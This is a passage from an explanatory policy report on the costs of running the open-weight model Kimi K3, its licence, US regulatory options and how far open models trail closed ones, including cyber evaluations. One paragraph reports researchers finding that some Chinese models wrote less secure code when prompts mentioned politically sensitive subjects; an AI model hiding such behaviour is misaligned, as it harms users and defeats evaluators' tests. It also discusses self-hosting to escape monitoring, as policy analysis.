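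Speculative decoding is a way around the ceiling. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, so a single reading of the weights can yield several tokens. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that this raised the speed on sixteen GB300s from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Wafer's figure of 118 already includes speculative decoding. Umans found that the method slowed its service down with many users at once, because the GPUs had no idle time to check guesses that turned out to be wrong.

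Hardware with enough memory for K3 can still run it very slowly. Hyperstack's 32 H100s generated 5.8 tokens a second. The GPUs were spread over four machines joined by ordinary Ethernet, they had to unpack the 4-bit weights before using them, and Hyperstack had set them up for a quick start rather than for speed.

Ordinary computer memory costs less per gigabyte than GPU memory but is much slower to read. One user in a discussion on the Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* proposed running the model on a second-hand server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory and a bandwidth of 300 to 340 GB a second. If the server had to read all the weights it used from that memory, it could generate at most about 2.3 tokens a second. The user planned to keep only the experts there and put the rest of the model on two old GPUs, and predicted 3 to 6 tokens a second.

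The idea is sound in principle. *KTransformers*, a paper on a system built for this purpose, explains that mixture-of-experts models suit a mix of ordinary memory and GPUs when there are few users, because they use only a small part of their large expert weights at any moment. But the proposed GPUs had 64 GB of memory in total, and the parts of K3 meant for them take 114 GB. The server had also not been built, and other users disputed its price of $6,230 to $9,150. One estimated that the newer type of memory alone would cost about $50,000.

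People have run compressed versions of K3 this way. The table sets their results beside the others, all for a single user.

| Machine | Version of Kimi K3 | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB300 GPUs | Full | 118, or 370 with speculative decoding |
| 8 MI355X GPUs | Full | 118 with speculative decoding |
| 32 H100 GPUs over Ethernet | Full | 5.8 |
| 8 H100 GPUs, with the experts in ordinary memory | About 1.7 bits per weight | 6.8 to 11.5 |
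| Home server, 768 GB of ordinary memory and two gaming GPUs | About 2 bits per weight | About 4 |

The home server's speed comes from *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second*, a second-hand summary of one user's report. Four tokens a second is close to reading speed, which is good enough for a chat but much less useful for long tasks. K3 always reasons in writing before it answers, and a programming job might require 100,000 tokens, which would take seven hours on the home server and 14 minutes at 118 tokens a second. The home server also processed the user's text at only 50 to 70 tokens a second, so it would need about three minutes to process a 10,000-token document before it wrote anything.

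### Self-hosting against the API price

In July 2026, Hyperstack rented out H100 GPUs for $2 an hour each, but could reclaim them when other customers needed them. At that rate, 32 GPUs cost $64 an hour. Moonshot's API charged $15 per million output tokens, so $64 would buy about 4.3 million tokens. To match that price, the rented GPUs would have to generate 1,185 tokens a second continuously. Hyperstack got 14 tokens a second with four simultaneous requests. At that speed, a million tokens cost about $1,270, or about 85 times the API price.

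Newer hardware comes much closer to breaking even. Dugan, who works for the cloud company DigitalOcean, priced a server with eight of AMD's MI350X GPUs at $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month. The server would break even at about 700 tokens a second. Umans measured 552 tokens a second on a similar server with eight B300s when 16 users sent long requests at the same time, and 907 under a heavier load. If that server also cost $38 an hour, a million output tokens would cost $19 at the lower speed and under $12 at the higher one.

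This comparison makes self-hosting look slightly worse than it is, because API customers also pay for input, the text they send. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens for new input and $0.30 for input its servers had recently processed and kept. Each of Umans' test requests had 8,192 tokens of new input and 1,000 of output, which would cost about four cents through the API. On such requests, a $38-an-hour server would break even at only 270 output tokens a second, a speed Umans easily exceeded.

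Keeping the machine busy is harder. Dugan estimates that one heavy user gets through about 50 million tokens a month, which would cost at most $750 through the API, so a private server would cost that user nearly 40 times as much. The server breaks even at around 40 such users, or one user with 40 AI agents working constantly. A firm also pays for the server overnight, even if its staff only use it during the day. Someone who needs K3 for one person can't save money by renting a smaller machine, because the weights take up the same memory however few people use them.

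### Why large hosts have the advantage

When several people use a model at the same time, the machine can batch their requests, reading a weight from memory once and using it for everyone's next token. Batching works fully for the parts of K3 that process every token, but less well for the experts, because different users' tokens go to different ones. With enough users, nearly every expert is needed anyway, and each read from memory serves many people.

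We can estimate the saving by assuming that each token uses a random 16 of the 896 experts. With *n* users, the chance that at least one of their tokens uses a given expert is 1 − (880/896)ⁿ. For 64 users this chance is 68%, so the machine reads about 68% of the expert weights, plus the 111 GB that all users share.

| Users at once | Data read for one token each | Data read per token |
|---|---|---|
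| 1 | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 16 | 474 GB | 30 GB |
| 64 | 1,101 GB | 17 GB |
| 512 | 1,558 GB | 3 GB |

Real tokens are spread less evenly across experts. Hugging Face user qtum found that in one layer the busiest expert received over a thousand times as many tokens as the quietest (*Kimi K3 GGUF*). Uneven use helps a small batch, because more of its tokens share the same experts. The calculation also ignores the users' conversations, which the machine must read separately for each person. Even so, a host with 512 users reads much less data for each token than someone with a private server, about a fortieth as much by this calculation.

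Batching lowers the cost per token but makes each user wait longer. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) measured this trade-off on programming tasks in August 2026. As the speed for each user fell from 200 tokens a second to 30, one GPU's total output rose from about 2,000 tokens a second to nearly 7,900, and the cost fell from $0.31 to $0.08 per million tokens.

Those prices can't be compared directly with the $15 price of output, because they count every token processed, including input, and in programming tasks most of the input is the same files and instructions sent repeatedly. But even the cheapest kind of token on Moonshot's API costs $0.30 per million, while the machines cost $0.10 per million tokens at 50 tokens a second per user, so a host that can fill its GPUs has a comfortable margin.

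Large hosts can also use better machines. The fastest system in SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* is NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 closely connected GPUs. It produces about 8,000 tokens a second per GPU, compared with 6,100 for the ordinary B300 server. A host with more than one server can also read users' input on one group of machines and write the answers on another, which helps because the two jobs strain the hardware in different ways. Umans did this with two B300 servers and served 64 users at once, each at 32 tokens a second or more.

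In March 2025, DeepSeek disclosed what it had cost to serve its V3 and R1 models for one day. It used an average of 227 servers with eight GPUs each, which cost $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The servers generated 168 billion tokens, at a cost of about 52 cents per million. DeepSeek calculated that it would have earned $562,027 if it had charged R1's full price for all usage, but it earned much less because its app was free and V3 was cheaper. These models were smaller than K3 and ran on older GPUs, so the figures are a poor guide to K3's prices. At the same rent per GPU, Hyperstack's set-up cost over a thousand dollars per million tokens. DeepSeek's cost per token was lower mostly because it had better engineering and many more users.

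Umans also shows that a host needn't be huge. It pays for itself without outside investors, had no arrangement with Moonshot, and was serving K3 to customers on the day the weights came out.

### Compressed models

People who can't afford 1.56 terabytes of fast memory can use a more compressed version of the model. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, offers K3 in several sizes. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* describes the smallest, which takes up 594 GB. Unsloth calls it a 1-bit version, although it averages about 1.7 bits per weight because the more sensitive parts keep more bits. It needs 610 GB of memory, in any mix of GPU and ordinary memory. Unsloth suggests running it on a large Mac Studio connected to a second computer.

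To measure how much quality the smaller versions lost, Unsloth compared each one's most likely next token with the full model's. The two tokens matched 79% of the time for the 594 GB version and 90% of the time for an 861 GB version. A different token isn't necessarily a mistake, because "large" may do as well as "big", but in a long calculation or program one wrong token can make everything after it wrong.

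qtum used a different measure, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is hesitating between. Lower is better. On the same passages, the full model scored 1.35 and Unsloth's 594 GB version 1.88. qtum then removed the 64 least useful experts from each layer of a similar version, bringing it down to 540 GB, small enough for a computer with 512 GiB of memory. Its perplexity was 1.96, not measurably worse than before the experts were removed. Cruder methods fail completely. When qtum tried to store the experts in little more than one bit each, perplexity rose to about 500,000.

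These tests show that a well-compressed K3 still writes sensible text, but not how well it can find a security hole or plan an experiment. qtum's test used about 6,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6* compared it with the best closed models only by asking each for an animation of a bursting aquarium. Scores for the full model will overstate what a hobbyist could do with K3 by an unknown amount, so assessing that requires testing the compressed version.

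Compression has also not kept up with the growth of the largest models. In July 2025, a 245 GB version of Moonshot's one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could run at about 5 tokens a second on a computer with one 24 GB GPU and 256 GB of ordinary memory, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K2*. A year later, the smallest usable version of K3, then Moonshot's best model, needed more than twice as much memory. Moonshot had already published K3 in 4 bits, so further compression could save less.

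### Models for one consumer GPU

A 24 GB gaming GPU can hold at most 48 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and fewer when it also has to store a conversation. Almost anyone can run models of that size. The smaller gpt-oss model fits in 16 GB. GLM-4.7-Flash, a Chinese model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, takes roughly 20 GB at just over 5 bits per parameter. *GLM-4.7-Flash IQ5_K Benchmark*, a test on a personal website, reports that the model generated 99 tokens a second on a workstation GPU and 20 on the computer's ordinary processor alone.

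The argument about danger depends on how good such models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in August 2025 that a model running on a single top gaming GPU could match the world's best models from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers may tune small models to do well on benchmarks. If the gap is the same now, in December 2026, a model running on such a GPU can match the best models from December 2025 to June 2026.

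The estimate may not hold here, since it is over a year old and describes average performance. A small model has less room to store facts, so it may catch up sooner in mathematics than in a subject that depends on obscure facts. Still, the estimate suggests that the cost of running a large model protects the public only for a while. If K3 turned out to have a dangerous ability, people without a data centre might get the same ability about a year later from a model that runs on a desktop computer, and no host would see what they did with it.

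### Who can run what

The table shows what six kinds of user could typically afford, given these costs. Every row will have exceptions.

| User | What they can run themselves | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Small models at full speed on a gaming computer; a compressed Kimi K3 at a few tokens a second with over 500 GB of memory | Speed, and the price of memory |
| Small firm | The full K3 on a rented eight-GPU server for about $38 an hour | Keeping the server busy enough to beat the API price |
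| Criminal group | The same as a small firm, if a provider will rent to it; otherwise smaller or compressed models | Money, skill and the provider's checks |
| University | Small and medium models on its own GPUs; the full K3 if it has a recent eight-GPU server or 32 older GPUs | Other researchers who need the same machines |
| Large host | The full K3 for thousands of customers at once | The supply of GPUs, and licence terms |
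| State | The full K3 on its own machines, in secret if it wishes | The supply of GPUs and engineers |

Nobody in the table has to buy a data centre, because the machines can be rented. Hyperstack started with no machines and had a working copy of the full K3 in about 52 minutes for $55, most of which went on the time spent downloading the weights. The company that rents out the machines knows who is paying but, unlike a host, doesn't receive the requests sent to the model.

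Avoiding a host is expensive for a single user, but not prohibitively so. If someone could rent Dugan's eight-GPU server for four hours at his rate, it would cost $152. At 118 tokens a second, the server would generate 1.7 million tokens in that time, which would cost about $25 through the API. The user would therefore pay six times as much for a model that no developer or host can monitor or switch off. Someone planning a serious crime might think that worth the money, though a company usually would not.

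Using K3 on a large scale costs more. A fraud operation that needed a billion tokens a month would have to run an eight-GPU server at more than half its capacity day and night, at a cost of nearly $28,000 a month. Producing ten times that output would take several servers and people who knew how to run them. Hardware costs therefore limit how much one group can do with K3 more than they limit how many groups can use it.

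## Who hosts open models, under which licences and laws

Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 will go through a host, because sharing a server costs much less than running a private one. Their access depends on how many companies offer the model, what its licence allows those companies to do, and what governments forbid.

### What the market records count

On the day K3's weights came out, Willison found seven hosts offering it on OpenRouter. Most matched Moonshot's prices, so at first customers could save little money by choosing a different host. K3 may have had more than seven hosts, because a host can sell access on its own website without joining a marketplace like OpenRouter.

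Models from Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and other Chinese companies dominate the usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, according to The News' *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Hugging Face counts downloads, while OpenRouter counts the tokens that pass through it. Chinese models also made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models, according to a joint report by two US House committees cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

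These numbers are a poor guide to how much people use each model. A company may download a model once and serve ten million customers with it, while a student's automated test may download a small model every night. OpenRouter has no record of customers who buy directly from a host. Developers' income is also a poor measure. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot's revenue from its paid API has reportedly tripled since K3's release, but someone who runs K3 privately on rented GPUs pays Moonshot nothing.

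Self-hosting is the biggest gap in the records of who runs open models. The company that rents out the machines bills for GPU hours, and the bill doesn't show which model ran on them. The model's developer may not know that the user exists, so someone has to ask a self-hosting company to find out which models it runs.

### What three companies told Congress

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees published their joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026, after seven months of requests for documents and briefings.

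Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, one version handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, for a total of about 120 million tasks a year. Airbnb said it had no agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). This use therefore adds nothing to Alibaba's sales of access to Qwen, and a download count might include only a few files for it.

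Engineers at DoorDash had tested, or at least downloaded, models from six or more Chinese companies. DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families to what it called "non-trivial" use, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 to run. That is a low threshold, since $5,000 pays for only five and a half days on a server able to run K3, at the $38 an hour that Dugan gives. DoorDash may have used the 25 families in 25 important products, or in a few products and many trials.

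Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. Its customers didn't know this, and it became public only after an independent developer recognised the base model.

The three cases show that large American companies rely on Chinese models for real work, but not how many do. The committees didn't draw a random sample, and they call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) reports that the committees' letter to DoorDash cited a post on X by its founder Andy Fang, so they had some reason to expect a relevant answer.

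The committees attribute the spread of Chinese models to their low cost, ease of customisation and near-best performance. In the most recent independent ranking they reviewed, the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Another House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be even harder to remove, since people can rename a model, alter it and build it into other products.

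DoorDash's evidence only partly supports them. The company could take up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but it could move most other uses to a different model almost immediately. Replacing a radio on a mast, by contrast, takes a crew and a truck. The comparison is stronger for products like Composer 2, whose customers have no way of knowing there is anything to replace. The chairmen want to solve that problem with an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from.

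### The licences

DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, both long-used software licences. The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work, provided they pass on the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 adds a grant of patent rights and a duty to mark altered files. Neither licence limits a host's size or income, or requires the host to pay the developer.

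Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition: any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. The K3 licence keeps similar language but moves further from the MIT text by adding a condition for hosts. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

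K3's threshold is much easier to reach than K2's, although both are $20 million. K2's applied to one product's monthly revenue, while K3's applies to the whole corporate group's annual revenue, whether or not any of it comes from AI. The table applies K3's condition to some invented companies.

| Company | Sells access to models? | Group revenue in 12 months | Needs an agreement to use K3? |
|---|---|---|---|
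| Hospital chain running K3 for its own staff | No | $2 billion | No |
| Independent host | Yes | $5 million | No |
| The same host after a large company buys it | Yes | $500 million | Yes |
| Cloud company | Yes | $50 billion | Yes, even for use in its own products |

The last answer follows from the licence's wording, which bars a host above the threshold from using the model "for any commercial purpose" until it signs. This ban covers more than hosting.

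Interconnected, a blog about technology and US-China relations, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. It said the agreements would probably give Moonshot a share of the hosts' revenue. On the day the weights came out, it wrote that US companies were already accepting the agreements.

Moonshot and the companies that host its models depend on each other. After K3's launch, Moonshot had too few machines to meet demand and had to stop taking new customers for a time. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones. With the K3 licence, Moonshot is trying to keep the publicity of open release while collecting money from the companies that profit from the release.

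Meta, an American company, has also set such terms. Its licence for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. That rule affected only a few of the largest technology companies, while Moonshot's affects most of the hosting industry.

A developer can enforce a licence only against people it can find and sue. Moonshot can sue a large cloud company, but it can do little about an anonymous seller who offers an uncensored version of K3 through a messaging app. Licence terms therefore determine which reputable companies host a model and at what price, but do much less to keep it from people who already break the law.

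### How a licence can expose hosts to regulators

An American company can host R1 without dealing with DeepSeek. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whose analysis Interconnected summarises, thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit this. The law behind most US sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, exempts "information or informational materials", and a court might decide that a downloaded model is information.

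The K3 licence leaves large hosts more exposed to US regulation. A host that signs a contract with Moonshot, and perhaps shares revenue with it, is clearly doing business with a Chinese company, and Interconnected argues that revenue makes such arrangements easier to regulate. The Commerce Department has a little-used power to block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries. The Treasury could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would make the contract illegal.

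Sanctions on Moonshot could therefore take K3 off the large American hosts without any law about hosting, because those hosts would need an agreement that they could not legally sign. Small hosts and companies running K3 for themselves need no agreement, so they might be able to continue, if Harrell is right about downloads. If a developer that uses the MIT licence were sanctioned in the same way, its American hosts would not have this problem, because they need no agreement with the developer. Chinese developers who want their models to stay available in the United States therefore have a reason to release them under simpler licences.

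### What Washington considered and what it adopted

After K3's launch in July 2026, the Trump administration reportedly considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Officials could also restrict government purchases.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on copies already downloaded | Status |
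|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Companies that export US goods or technology to the developer | None | Considered for Moonshot; Zhipu is already listed |
| Sanctions | Americans who do business with the developer | None directly, but large hosts of K3 would lose their contracts | Considered |
| Liability for hosts | US companies that serve Chinese models | The copies remain, but hosts have a reason to stop serving them | Considered |
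| Procurement ban | Government agencies, and contractors if the rule includes them | Those bound must stop using them | Adopted for DeepSeek in Pentagon systems; wider bans proposed |

The Entity List is the least suited to stopping Americans from using a model. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, including chips, but wouldn't forbid anyone from downloading K3. Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.AI, is already on the list. In September 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified Zhipu's latest release as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities so far. The listing may have slowed Zhipu, but it didn't stop the company from building and publishing a powerful model.

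The order could make companies liable simply for serving a Chinese model, or only for damage their customers did with it. The first kind of liability would in effect ban hosting these models. Under the second, companies could go on hosting them but would have a strong reason to check who their customers were and what they asked for. That would restore some of the monitoring lost when the weights leave the developer, though only for people who use a host.

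Congress has enacted narrower restrictions. The defence bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma wrote in September 2026 that every restriction Congress had passed worked through the government's own purchasing. MeriTalk reported that an earlier proposal, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries unless they had special approval.

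Private companies could still use Chinese models in November. Bot Mutiny read the first 20 of the House report's 50 pages and found no allegation that Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere had broken a law.

The House report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists among them an American programme to develop open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and the bill of materials. The chairmen would also ban Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems, with a narrow process for waivers.

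The bar on contract work would reach well into the private sector. A defence contractor's programmer who used Composer 2 would have been using a Moonshot model, probably without knowing it. The contractor could comply reliably only if its suppliers disclosed which models their products contained, so the procurement ban depends on the bill of materials.

Congress was also trying to make the ban less costly for American buyers. On 1 September a House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) had introduced. The bill directs the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models by identifying the obstacles to it. If such support produced a model as cheap and good as K3, companies might give up the Chinese ones without being ordered to, but training a competitive model takes far longer than writing a procurement rule.

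### Why export controls fit closed models better

The US government has much more direct power over closed models than over open ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreigner, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) uses the episode to introduce the harder case of published weights, and argues that controls can still work there, but only at the right "chokepoints".

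No letter to Moonshot could have done the same to K3 once its weights were public.

US export rules have not covered published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control on the weights of certain closed models but excluded weights that anyone could download, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The exclusion makes sense for enforcement, because a government can't license each export of a file that is already widely available. It would fit poorly with a goal of keeping powerful AI from rivals, who can get open models more easily than closed ones. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

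Congress could require a licence before an American developer first publishes a model's weights. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would defeat the purpose of open release, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. The controls also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open models. Such a rule could reduce the number of American open models without much changing the world's supply.

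### What a limit on hosting can reach

A government can't delete every copy of a downloaded model, but it can stop lawful companies from hosting it. Anyone who serves K3 cheaply to thousands of people needs many GPUs, which means large electricity bills, paying customers and a registered business that a government can find and fine. A small model that runs on a gaming computer needs no host, so limits on hosting would hardly affect it.

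If the United States closed the American hosts of K3, an occasional user would have to rent a whole server, at about six times the API price in the earlier example, and set up the software. Many people wouldn't bother. The closure would only inconvenience a company with its own engineers, unless the law also forbade private use.

Opponents reply that the people a government most wants to stop are the most likely to find another way, by using a host abroad or Moonshot's own API, or by paying for a private server. How much this matters depends on how many would switch. In the worst case of the earlier fraud example, 5,000 people used the model and committed 100 extra frauds a year. Suppose they all relied on American hosts, and those hosts closed. There would still be 80 extra frauds a year if 80% of the users went elsewhere, compared with 20 if only 20% did. No public record shows which share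 is closer to the truth, and it probably differs between amateurs and organised gangs.

Law-abiding companies would obey a ban on hosting open models. Airbnb, for example, would stop using Qwen if the law required it. A ban would therefore certainly burden lawful users, while its effect on criminals would depend on how determined they are.

American rules are even harder to apply to foreign armies. In July 2026 the Chinese military sought bids for a cyber training centre that had to include DeepSeek. Another of its projects was to use models from four Chinese companies on a network with no internet connection, according to procurement records that the House committees examined. An American rule about commercial hosts would not affect either project.

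Closing only the American hosts could also increase the risk that users' data goes to China. The House committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending that data there directly. A small firm that lost its American host might send the same data to Moonshot's servers. To prevent that, the government would have to block or forbid the use of the Chinese APIs too, and it would be better to start there if data were the main worry.

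Some opponents of restrictions suspect they are also meant to protect American sellers from cheap competition. Lawfare repeated an Axios report in which a single anonymous source "close to the Trump administration" described lobbying for a ban by leading AI companies or their allies. Anthropic, an obvious company to suspect, publicly opposed a ban the same month. Whatever the motive, American sellers of closed models would gain from a ban, because some customers who now use Chinese models would pay for theirs instead. The House committees themselves found that the United States lacks an open model that can compete at the price and performance customers want. The Chinese experts quoted in Global Times also warn of higher costs for American companies and consumers, though Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with its own interest in publishing that view.

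Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told Smalley that companies and utilities will, as usual, neglect safety and security for "a lower front end cost". He is right that a low price is not evidence of safety. His argument is a good reason for rules about power stations and government networks, where a mistake would harm the public, but a weaker reason for rules about a chatbot that helps people change a restaurant order.

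The protectionism charge is easier to judge if we ask what danger a measure is meant to prevent. If the worry is that criminals will use a model to break into computers, an equally capable American open model should face the same rule. A model's country of origin matters more if the worry is hidden behaviour. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. An ordinary test could miss that, so the government can reasonably refuse to use such a model in its own critical systems. It would still be wise to inspect American and closed models, as Sharma recommends, because country of origin is only a rough guide to whether code is safe.

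### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits laws that restrict speech, may protect the publication of weights. In a CNBC interview that Slashdot quoted, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said it was "ultimately impossible" to ban models already on the internet and that trying to do so could raise First Amendment issues. Sharma also doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful.

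The nearest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued so that he could publish a program he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that its source code, the text that programmers write and read, was speech, and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

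An essay in Lawfare argues that weights, unlike source code, only instruct a machine. People use source code to explain ideas to one another, but nobody reads a trillion numbers to learn what the author thinks. Another essay in Lawfare concludes that laws on language models regulate "pure speech" because the models' purpose is to produce language. On that view, courts should apply strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it serves a compelling public interest and restricts no more speech than it must.

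The first argument describes the file better, since a person can't read it. But researchers publish weights to share their results with other researchers, who study the numbers with software, and a court might see that as scientific communication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and advises legislators to build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway. That is sensible advice, because a court that disagreed could strike down a law that assumes weights aren't speech.

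Even if weights are speech, some limits on publishing them could be constitutional. A narrow rule against publishing a model that tests had shown to help with biological weapons would serve about as compelling an interest as a government can have. A ban on all Chinese models would be harder to defend, especially if its supporters relied on the House chairmen's complaint that a model brings in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". A ban on those grounds would come close to banning a product for its ideas. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad.

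The government's best recent precedent is the TikTok case of January 2025, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. The Court relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data. That reasoning might support limits on Moonshot's API, which receives its customers' messages, but it would give little support to a ban on running K3 on an American server that sends nothing to China.

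A rule about hosting would probably have a better chance in court than a rule about downloads. Hosting is a paid service, and the government regulates many services without deciding whether customers use them to speak. Limiting hosting would also reduce casual use the most. But a court would still ask why the government had singled out Chinese models, and the government would need a stronger reason than wanting to help their American competitors.

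### Whether China will keep publishing

American policymakers have mostly assumed that Chinese companies will keep releasing strong models. So far the Chinese government has wanted them to. According to the House report, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The report also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy on combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

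Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to release open models. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud business. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format designed for the coming generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026. If enough of the world uses these models, Chinese chips that run them well become easier to sell. But Sharma notes that adapting a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, so the tie between Chinese models and Chinese chips is weak for now.

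Open release also suits a country short of advanced chips, because companies can build on one another's work instead of repeating it. According to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and is quoted in The News, this openness lets China innovate close to the frontier despite its limited computing power. The commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that China's idea of general AI centres on goals such as higher manufacturing productivity and favours models tailored to particular industries. Factories can adapt an open model to their own machines, and the data they produce can help improve later models.

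These reasons could weaken. The Chinese government is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models. Alibaba has already tried offering the most advanced version of Qwen only on its own cloud, and Moonshot now wants contracts with large hosts. If a model were valuable to an army or a spy service, the Chinese government would also have the same reason to keep it in the country that the US government has had for controlling American models.

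The House chairmen object both to Beijing giving models away, which they think is meant to make other countries dependent, and to the restrictions it could later impose to exploit that dependence. The two objections are consistent, but the force of the second depends on how hard it is to switch models. Sharma thinks the dependence is still shallow, and that a ministry able to retrain on an American model within a few months is not locked in. Developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately use both American and Chinese base models. In her account, the danger is that a country trains its engineers and builds its tools around one family of models, and then no new models are added to that family.

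Neither Chinese nor American export controls could recall K3. Airbnb could keep running the Qwen models it has. But models become outdated quickly, and the companies and countries that now get a new Chinese model every few months would have to find another supplier, train their own, or pay for a closed one.

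## How far open models trail closed ones in tests

Closed models have usually reached each new level of ability first, and open models have followed some months later. This delay, the capability lag, matters to the claim that existing models are harmless. If the lag is short, an ability that a closed developer keeps behind safeguards today may soon be in a model anyone can download.

### How to measure a lag

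Researchers measure how far an open model trails closed ones by running it on a set of tests and finding the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026.

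By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The lag drops when a strong open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. If no other open model had overtaken it, it would have been 195 days behind by the time K3.1 Pro replaced it. Lags measured on release day are therefore at their lowest.

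How much more closed models can do depends on how fast they are improving, as well as on the lag in months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, using data from the research organisation METR on the length of task that models can complete. Closed models were doubling that length every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grew by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. If the best closed model could manage 12-hour tasks, the best open one could manage tasks of about seven hours. If the length doubled every three months instead, the same lag would mean a factor of 2.8.

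The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates models on a scale much like the one used for chess players. It estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model succeeds half the time, the stronger one succeeds about 91% of the time.

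### The estimates for 2026

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two tests the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to measure hacking ability. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest 18 need only a technical background, and the hardest 8 need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. In the second test, the model has to break into a simulated network one step at a time.

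AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 just before its weights were released, and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI has estimated several times how far open models trail closed ones in different abilities, and lists the results in *Open-weight models*. Its October estimate for hacking is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

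| Date in 2026 | Source | Open model | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
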